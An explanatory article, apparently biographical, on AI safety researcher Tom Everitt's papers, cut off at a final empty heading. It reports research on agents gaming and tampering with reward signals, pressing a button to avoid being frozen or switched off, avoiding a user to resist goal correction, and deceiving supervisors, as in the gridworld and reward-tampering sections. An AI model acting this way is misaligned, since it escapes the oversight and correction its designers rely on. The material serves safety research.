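# Tom Everitt: from a doctorate under Marcus Hutter to AI safety research at Google DeepMind

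## Studies in Sweden and the first work with Marcus Hutter

Tom Everitt is a Swedish computer scientist who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He studies how to keep highly capable AI systems pursuing the goals people intend. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU) in 2018 under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists him as a core contributor to DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. He began with the mathematics of ideal agents that no computer could run and now works at a company that builds real ones, so his career is a fair test of how much the theory is worth.

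He started out in Umeå, in the north of Sweden, with cognitive science, a mixture of computer science, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and psychology. He liked it and left after a year. In a 2023 alumni profile, Stockholm University's *He became an AI researcher*, Everitt explains that he "wanted to focus more on rigorous theory", and so he moved to Stockholm to study mathematics. He kept up the other interests, taking many courses in theoretical philosophy and others in computer science with an emphasis on AI. The mathematics department let its students choose much of their own programme, and Everitt credits that freedom with giving him a good foundation for AI research. (The department published the profile, so some kindness towards the department is to be expected.)

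Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, a short biography written while he was a doctoral student, lists a 2010 bachelor's thesis called *Automated Theorem Proving*, after the field in which programs search for mathematical proofs. His master's thesis, which he presented in Stockholm on 21 March 2013, set the direction for his later work. In *Universal Induction and Optimisation: No Free Lunch?*, Everitt (2013) asked whether a general theory of how to learn from observations also helps in searching for the best of many options.

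### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Induction is reasoning from particular observations to a general rule or a forecast. It is always uncertain because many rules fit any finite set of observations. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out a precise way to choose among them, now called Solomonoff induction.

A predictor sees bits one at a time and has to predict the next one. It starts with every computer program that might be producing the sequence and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of program length, so a 10-bit program gets 2⁻¹⁰ and a 20-bit program gets 2⁻²⁰. It then discards the programs whose output contradicts the data and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights. For example, if the data so far are "01" fifty times over, one program that fits prints "01" forever, and a longer one that also fits prints "01" fifty times and then only ones.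 If their lengths are 10 and 20 bits (invented numbers), the shorter program outweighs the longer by 1,024 to 1, so together they overwhelmingly favor a zero as the next bit.

This is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. A complicated explanation that fits the data gets less weight but is never ruled out. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, describes Solomonoff's system as provably very quick to learn to predict any sequence that has a computable probability distribution. However, nobody can run the system, because the calculation ranges over all programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an output.

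Solomonoff's predictor also cannot influence what it predicts. Legg's example is forecasting the movement of the planets, which the forecast does not affect. In chess, however, each move a player makes changes what comes next. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the theory to cases like this by combining it with sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions when each one affects what follows. The result was AIXI, his mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI uses the setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent is given a numerical reward for what it does and learns to collect more reward.

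AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and works out how much reward a given course of action would bring in each. It multiplies each reward by the environment's weight, which again is smaller when the shortest program for that environment is longer, and adds up the results. Then it takes the action with the highest total. After each observation, it drops the environments that no longer fit and repeats the calculation. AIXI therefore learns and plans with one formula, without being told beforehand what sort of environment it is in.

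Legg reports Hutter's proof that agents such as AIXI converge to optimal behaviour wherever a general agent can do so at all. There is no matching guarantee of how fast they converge, and researchers have shown that fast convergence is impossible in some settings. AIXI also needs infinite computing power. Legg wrote that attempts to scale the theory down had not produced practical algorithms that the mainstream had adopted, and that its main use so far had been in the theoretical study of superintelligent machines. That is little help to someone building a product, but it suits safety research. In a 2024 talk listed in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, Hutter argued that very intelligent agents would act to further their goals, that this is a potential hazard unless those goals match human ones, and that researchers can use AIXI to examine the problem with mathematical rigour. Everitt's doctoral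 thesis does this at length.

Hutter is German and took his doctorate in physics in Munich before moving to AI. In *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he says he has worked on the foundations of induction and reinforcement learning since 2000, first at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and later at ANU. He says he likes problems "on the boundary between Science and Philosophy", provided they have a chance of being solved within his expected lifespan. Such problems probably appealed to Everitt, a mathematics student who had taken many philosophy courses.

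Shane Legg was an earlier doctoral student of Hutter's. He did his thesis work at IDSIA, and in 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg is still a leading figure there, and in 2026 he, Hassabis and James Manyika signed the essay introducing the DeepMind Institute, which publishes the laboratory's thinking about AGI. So when Everitt presented his master's thesis, Legg was already running the company that would later employ Everitt and, from 2019, Hutter.

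### A free lunch, but a small one

Everitt's thesis and his first paper with Hutter concern optimisation, in which points are tried one at a time to find where a function is highest. A chemist who wants the mixture that cures the most patients faces this problem. Each trial is expensive, so a good search method needs few of them.

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that if every possible function is equally likely, all search methods do equally well on average, as long as none of them tries the same point twice. A method that moves towards higher values finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that moves towards lower values. This and similar results are called "no free lunch" theorems, and people often cite them to argue that no search method can be good in general.

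An example with three points, A, B and C, shows where the result comes from. One point holds the maximum, and the score is the number of probes needed to find it. If each point is equally likely to hold the maximum, any search order takes 1, 2 or 3 probes with equal probability, for an average of 2. Now suppose the probabilities are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C. Starting with A takes (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 3) = 1.75 probes on average, while leaving A until last takes (1/4 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/2 × 3) = 2.25. The free lunch is the quarter of a probe that knowing where to look first saves on average, compared with searching blindly.

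Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint found the exact condition in 2004. All search methods perform equally well, on every measure of performance, exactly when functions that take the same values equally often are equally probable, even if they take those values at different points. The equal probabilities in the example meet this condition, but the unequal ones don't. Whether one method can outperform another therefore depends on which functions one expects to meet. Treating all functions as equally probable is a strong assumption, because almost all of them are patternless noise, which gives a search method nothing to exploit.

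Hutter had already made this complaint about supervised learning. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam’s Razor in Supervised Learning*, argued that a learner which favours simple hypotheses can succeed on all the interesting classification problems without special knowledge of each domain. Tor Lattimore, another of Hutter's doctoral students, had moved to the University of Alberta by the time he worked with Everitt and Hutter on optimisation. In July 2014 Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, replaced the equal probabilities with Solomonoff's.

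They reasoned that if some unknown computer program generates the function, it makes more sense to spread belief evenly over programs than over functions. Each function f then gets a probability proportional to 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces f. Everitt and colleagues proved that this prior provides a free lunch once the search space is large enough. The proof compares two functions that are zero everywhere except at a single point. If that point is the first on the list, a short program can describe the function, and its length need not grow with the list. But there are too few short programs to cover every position. On a list of about a million points (2²⁰), at least one position needs a program of 19 bits or more. So two functions with the same values in different places get different probabilities, and the condition for a tie fails. Matthew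 Streeter had reached a similar result in 2003, under conditions that were much harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues' only condition was the size of the search space, and they also proved a version for the measure most people care about, the number of probes before the maximum is found.

Then they showed that the free lunch is small. For any search method that a computer can run, a short program can simulate the method on every possible function and print the one on which it does worst. Because the program is short, that function counts as simple, and it keeps a fixed share of the probability however large the space becomes. The average number of probes must therefore grow in proportion to the number of points. One search method may still beat another by some factor, but each must examine, on average, a fraction of the space that doesn't shrink toward zero as the space grows.

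Allowing methods that no computer could run, such as the ideal search for this prior, does not help either. The obstacle is the needle-in-a-haystack function, which is 1 at one point and 0 everywhere else. With 1,024 points, specifying the needle's position takes about 10 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary yes-or-no function takes about 1,024. Needle functions are therefore simple, and the prior favours them. Each gets a probability of roughly 1/1,024 times some constant, and there are 1,024 of them, so their combined probability stays about the same for any number of points. But no method can search them efficiently, because each miss returns 0 and gives no hint of where to probe next. Finding the needle takes an average of (1,024 + 1)/2, or 512.5, probes whatever the method.

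Everitt and colleagues rightly warn against making too much of this. The constants in their bounds can be extremely small. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, the constant is of the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so for a space of a billion points the theorem guarantees only that the search will need at least a minute fraction of one probe, which is trivially true. The positive results have a similar weakness, because "large enough" depends on the choice of reference computer and is not quantified in the proof. The two sets of results settle a question of principle, but how much a preference for simplicity helps on problems of ordinary size remains open.

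Optimisation turns out to be harder than prediction, where the same prior works almost perfectly. Everitt and colleagues attribute this partly to a choice that a predictor, which is given its data, does not face. A searcher must use each probe either to learn the shape of the function or to test the point that currently looks best, and a probe used for one purpose may not help with the other. Everitt had reached the same conclusion in his master's thesis, which found that universal induction escapes the classical no-free-lunch theorems but works much less well in optimisation than in sequence prediction. The citation database Scopus counts only ten works that cite the paper.

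They ended by admitting that simplicity alone does not measure how hard a function is to optimise, and that they were unsure what would. *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, a paper for a November 2014 workshop in Hobart, Tasmania, gave a partial answer within months. Its lead author was Tansu Alpcan, an engineer at the University of Melbourne. For each program that solves a problem, Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter add the program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The lowest sum is the problem's difficulty. Each program must also print a proof that its answer is right, because otherwise a program that simply printed the correct number would make every problem look trivial.

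Adding length to the logarithm of time makes knowledge count the same whether the program contains it from the start or has to search for it. A program can find the best of 1,024 candidates by checking them all, which takes about 1,024 steps and so adds 10 to the score. Alternatively, its programmer can write the answer into the code, which typically takes about 10 bits and also adds 10. However, the definition does not fill the gap that the free-lunch paper left, because it applies to problems in which the solver can read the function's formula. A needle in a haystack is usually easy to find in such problems, because the formula shows where it is.

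Everitt gave Stockholm University as his affiliation on both 2014 papers. He therefore probably began his doctorate in Canberra around the end of that year or later, though a paper's affiliation can lag a move by some months.

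## Doctoral research at the Australian National University

In Canberra, Everitt moved from search problems to studying how to give goals to an agent that may be far more intelligent than the people who built it, a question he has worked on since. Slides from 2016 list Laurent Orseau and Stephen Gould as co-supervisors alongside Hutter. Orseau had already studied how ideal agents might cheat their own reward signals, and he later worked with Everitt from DeepMind. Gould was a computer vision researcher at ANU.

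*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018), a technical report from the end of the doctorate, explains why the question is hard. It begins with the worry that people may find it nearly impossible to control a system much more intelligent than themselves if it is trying to escape. But the designers have one advantage because they choose the system's goals. A more intelligent system is no threat if it strives only to help people achieve what they want.

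Choosing the goals is hard partly because human values are so specific. Everitt and Hutter borrow an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one happy experience repeats everywhere until the end of the universe. That future has plenty of happiness, but most people find it repulsive because it has no variety or growth. Anyone who tries to list what matters will probably leave something out. The other difficulty is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. A reward signal, for example, may track good performance until a capable agent finds a way to raise the signal without performing well.

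### An agent that can change its own goals

An agent with access to its own code could also replace its goal with an easier one. Everitt studied when an agent would choose to do this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), which he wrote with Hutter, Daniel Filan and Mayank Daswani. Filan and Daswani were also at ANU.

Their example is a generally intelligent program that plays chess through a text interface. It types in its moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible course of events, is the latest reward. The designers expect it to look for good moves, but a bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces the utility function with one that always returns 1. From then on its utility is at its maximum, and it only has to make sure that nobody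 changes the function back.

Whether the program types the command depends on how it values the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it expects a reward of 0.5 per step if it plays seriously, and that after the reset it would play carelessly and get 0.1. Each step counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, so a steady 1 per step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and playing on at 0.5 per step is worth 5.

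A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. After the reset, that function always returns 1, so the agent values the reset at 10 and types the command. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that changing its own code won't change its behaviour. It therefore values both options at 5, or 0.5 per step, and may reset itself by accident because they are tied. A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts how the reset would change its play. It therefore values the reset at 1 and keeps playing.

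Everitt and colleagues proved that this holds generally. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or policy (the rule for choosing actions) that the agent will have at the next step. A successor with a different goal can at best match the current agent by the current agent's utility function, and usually it will do worse. A realistic agent that plans optimally therefore never makes a change that leaves it worse off by its original utility function. They concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

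Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in 2012, that an agent of this sort has at least one optimal policy under which it doesn't modify itself. Another policy, equally good by the agent's own measure, might still involve self-modification. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy, which makes it the more useful guarantee for safety. It also means designers don't need to write a penalty for self-modification into the utility function. Such a penalty would be hard to word because some changes are welcome, such as a rewrite that makes the program faster without changing its behaviour.

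The result qualifies a well-known 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. The realistic agent reasons this way, but the hedonistic agent, which may be equally intelligent, discards its goal at the first opportunity. Goal preservation therefore depends on how an agent values the future as well as on its intelligence, and a designer who has not thought about self-modification could easily build one of the other two agents. Omohundro could reply that an agent which swaps its goal for a trivial one was never really pursuing the original goal. That seems fair, but the chess program's designer would still have a program that abandons the goal it was given.

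Self-preservation, another drive that Omohundro expected of intelligent systems, is just as sensitive to design. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, and in a second 2016 paper, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Jarryd Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will die. Death counts as zero reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1, zero is the worst possible outcome, so AIXI tries to stay alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes zero the best possible outcome and leads AIXI to seek death, even though shifting all rewards by the same amount normally doesn't change what a reinforcement learner prefers.

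The self-modification theorem applies only to agents that plan perfectly, so it guarantees nothing about an agent that misjudges what its successor will do. "Harmless" also means harmless according to the utility function the agent starts with. If the designers chose that function badly, a realistic agent has an incentive to keep it and resist correction.

A realistic chess program may still cheat. Its utility function is the reward it receives, so if a different bug let it set the reward to 1, it could do so without changing its goals. This is reward tampering, which Everitt called wireheading at the time. In a companion paper, *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter proposed that an agent should treat the reward as evidence about a utility function it has to learn, rather than as the thing to maximise. They also restricted the agent, roughly,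 to actions for which the reward it expects to receive matches the reward predicted by its beliefs about the utility function. Fixing the reward sensor at its maximum breaks that match, so the designers don't need to list which actions count as wireheading.

### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

The following year, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) put the idea of treating reward as evidence to a harder test. It treated wireheading as one case of a broader problem, in which an agent has to learn what is good from a reward that may be wrong. Everitt's work with Victoria Krakovna and Shane Legg, both at DeepMind, began with this paper. The other co-authors were Hutter and Orseau, who was also at DeepMind by then.

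The problem can arise without clever scheming by the agent. In 2016, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect a high reward by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, though it lost every race. Everitt and colleagues add the imaginary example of a house robot that discovers it can get the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor.

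They give every state of the world two rewards. The *true reward* measures how good the state is by the designers' intentions, and the *observed reward* is the number the agent receives. A corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. In most states it changes nothing, but in the lagoon it turns a true reward of 0 into a high observed reward. This is worse than ordinary noise because the error is the same every time, so the agent can't average it out by trying again.

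They measure performance by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than an ideal agent that knows from the start which world it is in. Their first theorem is that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the robot can stand in the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, or bake cakes, where it observes 0. In one world these readings are right. In the mirror world the corruption reverses them, so the shower is truly worth 0 and the cakes 1. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a fraction p of its time in the shower, it earns a true reward of p per step in the first world and 1 − p in the second, whereas the ideal agent earns 1 in either. The robot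 minimises its worst-case loss by splitting its time equally, which loses half a point per step in both worlds, while always choosing the shower risks losing a whole point per step.

The authors compare this to the no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which Everitt had worked on first. A preference for simple explanations gave a small advantage in optimisation, but it probably makes things worse here, because the simplest explanation of any set of readings is that they are all correct, and an agent that believes this will keep circling in the lagoon.

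Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since they had allowed observed and true reward to be unrelated. They therefore made the problem much easier by assuming that only a limited number of states can be corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are plentiful. Of the states that might be corrupt, at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

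Everitt and colleagues then compared an ideal agent that maximises observed reward with one that maximises its best estimate of the true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence, as the 2016 proposal recommended. They proved that both can fail almost completely. With n states that might be corrupt, the average loss per step can approach 1 − 1/n, which is 0.9 for ten states. No agent could do worse, because under the assumptions even the worst of ten states is worth 0.1.

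The first agent fails in the same way as the agent in the boat race. The second fails because it cannot tell which states are corrupt. After exploring every state, it settles on one whose observed reward it believes is the best sign of high true reward, but a corrupt state can show exactly that observed reward.

This result is relevant to a popular proposal in AI safety, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from how they behave. The best-known version is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. Everitt and colleagues regard CIRL as a way of building the second agent. In their example, a CIRL agent misinterprets what its supervisor does in a certain state as a wish to stay there, and so greatly overestimates how desirable the state is. Everitt again argued in his doctoral thesis that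 uncertainty about human preferences does not by itself solve the problem of reward corruption.

The theorem shows only that a cautious agent can fail for some sets of possible worlds and some starting beliefs, not that it usually will. A cautious agent also has a reason to use better evidence when someone supplies it, whereas an agent that only maximizes its sensor reading would stay in the shower even if it knew the sensor was broken. Uncertainty therefore still seems useful, provided the agent also has a source of information that the corruption can't affect.

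Everitt also studied whether such uncertainty would make a robot accept being switched off. Hadfield-Menell's group had modelled this as a game between a robot and a somewhat irrational human who can press the switch. In a 2017 paper, Tobias Wängberg, Mikael Böörs, Elliot Catt, Everitt and Hutter instead modelled the human as a rational player whose preferences vary at random. This let them calculate the robot's best action for any beliefs it might hold and any degree of human irrationality.

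### Two partial remedies

Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is to give the agent reward information from more than one source. An ordinary reinforcement learner learns how good a state is only by being in it, so it has no other information to check a corrupt state's reward against. In what they call *decoupled* reinforcement learning, the agent can learn about one state while in another. For example, it might read stories about how people judge various situations, or a supervisor might carefully assess some states from a laboratory where the designers have made sure nothing distorts the assessment.

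If no such safe place exists, the agent can collect readings from several states and go with the majority. For example, if at most three states are corrupt and seven different states each provide a reading of how good the shower is, at least four of the readings are right. In general, the agent needs more than twice as many readings as there can be corrupt states. Everitt and colleagues concluded that learning from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the scheme with the supervisor, were the safest of the methods they compared. CIRL came out worse because the agent may have to judge a state from what the supervisor does in that same state.

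"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" claims only that richer information can sometimes deal completely with reward corruption caused by systematic sensory errors. Taking a majority vote among sources depends on a known limit to how many of them are wrong. If one misunderstanding affects most of them, or an agent has deceived all its supervisors, the majority will be wrong too.

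The other remedy is *quantilisation*, an idea from Jessica Taylor, in which an agent picks at random among good options instead of always taking the one that looks best. In another example with invented numbers, up to ten of 1,000 states are corrupt, and at least 100 have a true reward of 0.9 or more. An agent that always takes the highest reading may settle in a corrupt state worth almost nothing. An agent that picks at random from all the states with readings of at least 0.9 is, at worst, choosing among 100 good states and ten corrupt ones. It then picks a good one ten times out of eleven, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 10/11, or about 0.82.

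This works because good states far outnumber corrupt ones. If only three of the 1,000 states were good, a random choice among the high readings would usually land on a corrupt one. The agent also gives up the chance of doing as well as possible, which a company trying to build the most capable system may not accept. Everitt and colleagues supported their argument with proofs and used some simple experiments only to illustrate the results.

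### The literature review and the thesis

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) collected references for what they called an emerging field. They listed the safety problems that researchers had identified and recent attempts to solve them, and covered forecasts of when AGI will arrive, what might follow, and public policy. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence published the review in July 2018, in a track that accepted 15 of 43 submissions.

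His doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, dates from the same year. In their 70-page technical report of June 2018, Everitt and Hutter bring the earlier papers into one scheme, which sorts the ways a reinforcement learner's goals can go wrong by where its reward comes from. The designers may program a reward function in advance, a human may give rewards while the agent runs, or the agent may learn a reward function from people as it runs. For each arrangement, they give examples of failure and suggest design changes that would remove the cause.

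They also define misalignment as a quantity. The human designer has a true utility function, which nobody can write down, and the agent has its own. Everitt and Hutter scale both functions to average zero and vary by the same amount, then take the average size of the gap between them over the futures that the agent's own behaviour makes likely. Disagreements about situations that the agent never brings about therefore don't count, while a small flaw in its goals counts for a lot if the agent seeks out the situations where the flaw matters, as the boat-racing agent did.

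Everitt and Hutter rename the realistic and ignorant agents from the self-modification paper and distinguish them by how they make predictions. The realistic agent, now called "self-corruption aware", predicts what will happen if it adopts a policy now, allowing for later changes to that policy, while the ignorant agent assumes that the policy will stay in force forever. Everitt and Hutter also use the decoupled data from the 2017 paper as a tool for agents that learn their reward function from people.

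This work concerns ideal agents that reason perfectly about probabilities. Everitt and Hutter admit that practical agents rarely do, but argue that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the ideal, so the theory should fit better as systems improve. They loosely compare a neural network to an ideal reasoner that favours some hypotheses over others, but warn against reading too much into the comparison. The doctoral work's connection to real machines is weakest here. The expectation that capable systems will come to resemble ideal reasoners is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than evidence, and the theorems don't establish how close a system must come before they apply.

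Hutter lists the report as the first winner in the second round of the AI Alignment Prize, a competition announced on the forum LessWrong. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested sorting the different types of wireheading. Pedro Ortega helped with the causal graphs, which show what influences what in every arrangement. In 2019, Everitt and Hutter replaced the report with a paper on reward tampering that relied much more on causal graphs.

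## Joining DeepMind and the work on reward tampering

Everitt began working at DeepMind in the second half of 2017, before finishing his doctorate. His slides from August that year give ANU as his only affiliation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from November, lists him under both DeepMind and ANU, as does a draft from April 2018. He may have started as an intern or as a permanent employee, since either could list DeepMind as an affiliation.

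Everitt already knew several members of the safety team. Jan Leike, the paper's lead author, was also a former doctoral student of Hutter's, and had written about decision theory with Everitt and Hutter in 2015. Krakovna, Orseau and Legg had worked with Everitt on corrupted rewards. Pedro Ortega helped him with causal graphs, and Ramana Kumar later joined him in studying how agents might tamper with their rewards. The group also trained real agents, which Everitt had rarely done at ANU.

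### Safety tests on small grids

The gridworlds are nine test environments that cover eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, and the agent moves one cell at a time. The agent trains on a visible reward, which in several environments subtracts a point per step and adds 50 points for reaching a goal. The experimenters also keep a performance score that the agent never sees, which measures what they want from it. The visible reward and the performance score correspond to the observed and true rewards in the corrupted-reward paper.

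In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the environments, lists a reward of 45 for that route but a hidden score of 35, because the hidden score deducts ten points for the stuck box. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so that the agent could still put it back, and scores 43 on both counts. An agent that sees only the reward will therefore choose the shortest route, although its designers prefer the longer one.

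Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that were new at the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. Where the visible and hidden scores conflicted, both algorithms usually learned to collect a high reward but did badly on the hidden score. They took a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor was absent. In a garden where the reward counted the tomato plants that looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every plant look watered.

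Both algorithms were bound to fail, as Leike and colleagues more or less admit, because neither could learn about the hidden score. One can call the tests unfair for the same reason. They reply that real reward functions will contain mistakes, so a safe agent has to follow the spirit of its instructions. They suggest that an agent might do this by preferring reversible actions in general or asking people for feedback.

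The off-switch environment gave a less predictable result. A tile on the way to the goal has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at 100 steps. A button disables the freezing but takes four extra steps to reach. An agent that ignores the button earns 42 points or loses 100, for an average of −29, while an agent that presses it always earns 38. The experimenters want the agent to leave the button alone. A2C learned to press it, but Rainbow did not.

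The difference comes from how the algorithms learn. Rainbow estimates the value of the best behaviour it could follow, even if something keeps it from behaving that way. After a small change to the code, its training data recorded the move the environment forced on it when the tile froze it, not the move it had chosen, so it never learned that its own choice led to getting stuck.

The property that made Rainbow easy to interrupt also made it fail to account for damage to itself. In another environment, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90% of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drank it because it estimated its later rewards as if it could still walk straight to the gold. A variant that learned from its actual behaviour, using an update rule called Sarsa, avoided the flask. The trade-off between the two is much the same as that between the ignorant and realistic agents in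 Everitt's 2016 paper.

The environments have stayed in use longer than the algorithms. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text to language models. The prompts give the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves but leave out the goal and the safety rules. This is partly a precaution against models that have already read about the tests. Still, each hidden score covers only one small environment, and Leike and colleagues warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one.

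### Learning the reward from people

Outside a gridworld, nobody can write down the hidden score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which Everitt and Legg co-wrote, therefore proposed that a machine should learn it from people. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, for instance by picking the better of two attempts. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and the agent trains on the model's scores while the feedback continues. The proposal assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. Where people can't judge the result unaided, helpers trained in the same way would assist them. For a system that writes fantasy novels, helpers could summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues did not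 know whether mistakes would compound as helpers were used to train other helpers, and they stressed that success was not guaranteed. They also repeated a warning from Borja Ibarz and colleagues, who had frozen a reward model for Atari games and trained a new agent on it. The model's scores rose while the agent's real game scores fell sharply.

Continued feedback can repair loopholes that people notice. Some sceptics argue that this will not be enough for a strong optimiser, because feedback is only a proxy for what people want, and people will miss many cases where the two differ. In a later online discussion, Everitt replied that this wasn't obvious, because the helpers that check an agent improve along with it. He suggested that designers could have the agent maximise the feedback people would have given without its influence, to stop it from changing their preferences into ones that are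 easier to satisfy. He also thought that people contradict themselves mainly in borderline cases, and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed.

The sceptics' best answer is that exposing a deception would have to be easier than carrying it out in nearly every case, because a hostile optimiser will look for the exceptions. Everitt's reply assumes that judging is easier than doing. That holds for many tasks, but an optimiser needs only one where it fails, so the reply doesn't settle the objection.

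### Causal influence diagrams

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which Everitt wrote with Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Legg, sets out a method for checking, before an agent is built, whether its design gives it a reason to cheat.

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects. Squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. The format combines influence diagrams, which decision analysts have used since the 1980s, with the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

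A robot vacuum cleaner might get a reward that depends on how clean the floor looks to a camera. In a diagram of this example, a square represents the robot's action, circles represent the dirt on the floor and the camera picture, and a diamond represents the reward. Arrows run from the action to the dirt, from the dirt to the picture, and from the picture to the reward. If the robot can also cover the lens, another arrow runs directly from the action to the picture. A third circle represents visitors with muddy shoes, with an arrow running from it to the dirt but none running to it from the action.

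An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to the reward. No such path passes through the visitors, so the robot has no incentive to influence them, though it might gain from knowing when they will come. One path to the reward runs through the dirt, as the designers intended. Another reaches the picture without passing through the dirt. If the designers put the camera out of the robot's reach, the second path disappears.

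The diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. They also depend on what the designer knows. A designer who doesn't know that the robot can reach the lens will leave out the arrow and wrongly conclude that the robot has no way to cheat. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) later gave exact tests for reading incentives from a diagram.

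### Tampering with the reward function

In these years, Everitt used the diagrams mainly in the paper that replaced his 2018 report. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna (2019) asked which designs would leave an agent with no incentive to tamper, however capable it became. The philosophy journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2021.

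They use "tampering" narrowly, to mean that an agent interferes with the process that produces the reward, either by changing the reward function or by corrupting the information that goes into it. The boat that circles the lagoon is gaming the reward instead, because it exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing it.

A reward function is usually a program on a nearby computer, and an agent that can reach the program can change it. In some versions of *Super Mario World*, a bug lets players run any code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could, in principle, use this bug to set its own score.

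The paper's running example is a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object there counts as +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the settings initially reward rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also flip either setting itself by stepping on a special tile.

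An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the rewards for diamonds and rocks to +1 each and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives 3 points per step, whereas the designers' function would give 1 − 2 = −1. The agent has an incentive to tamper because it evaluates its future by the rewards the program will produce after the change.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 remedy is to have the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function, so higher rewards from an altered function do not count. The realistic and ignorant agents of 2016 both work this way. Everitt and colleagues rename them "TI-considering" and "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to undo one's own earlier work when one's goals change.

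The realistic agent foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user, leaves the tiles alone and keeps collecting rocks. The ignorant agent plans as though its present goal will always guide it, so it has no reason to avoid the user. On this grid it gets the correction and collects diamonds. The realistic agent looked like the safe choice in 2016, but it is the worse one here. However, the ignorant agent also doesn't guard its reward function against accidents. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designer. They suggest that algorithms like Rainbow may naturally be ignorant and some variants of Sarsa realistic, which fits the results with the off switch and the whisky.

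Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the reward function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The realistic agent also needs its reward function to carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might change a setting just to learn from the user's reaction.

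### Learning without steering the teacher

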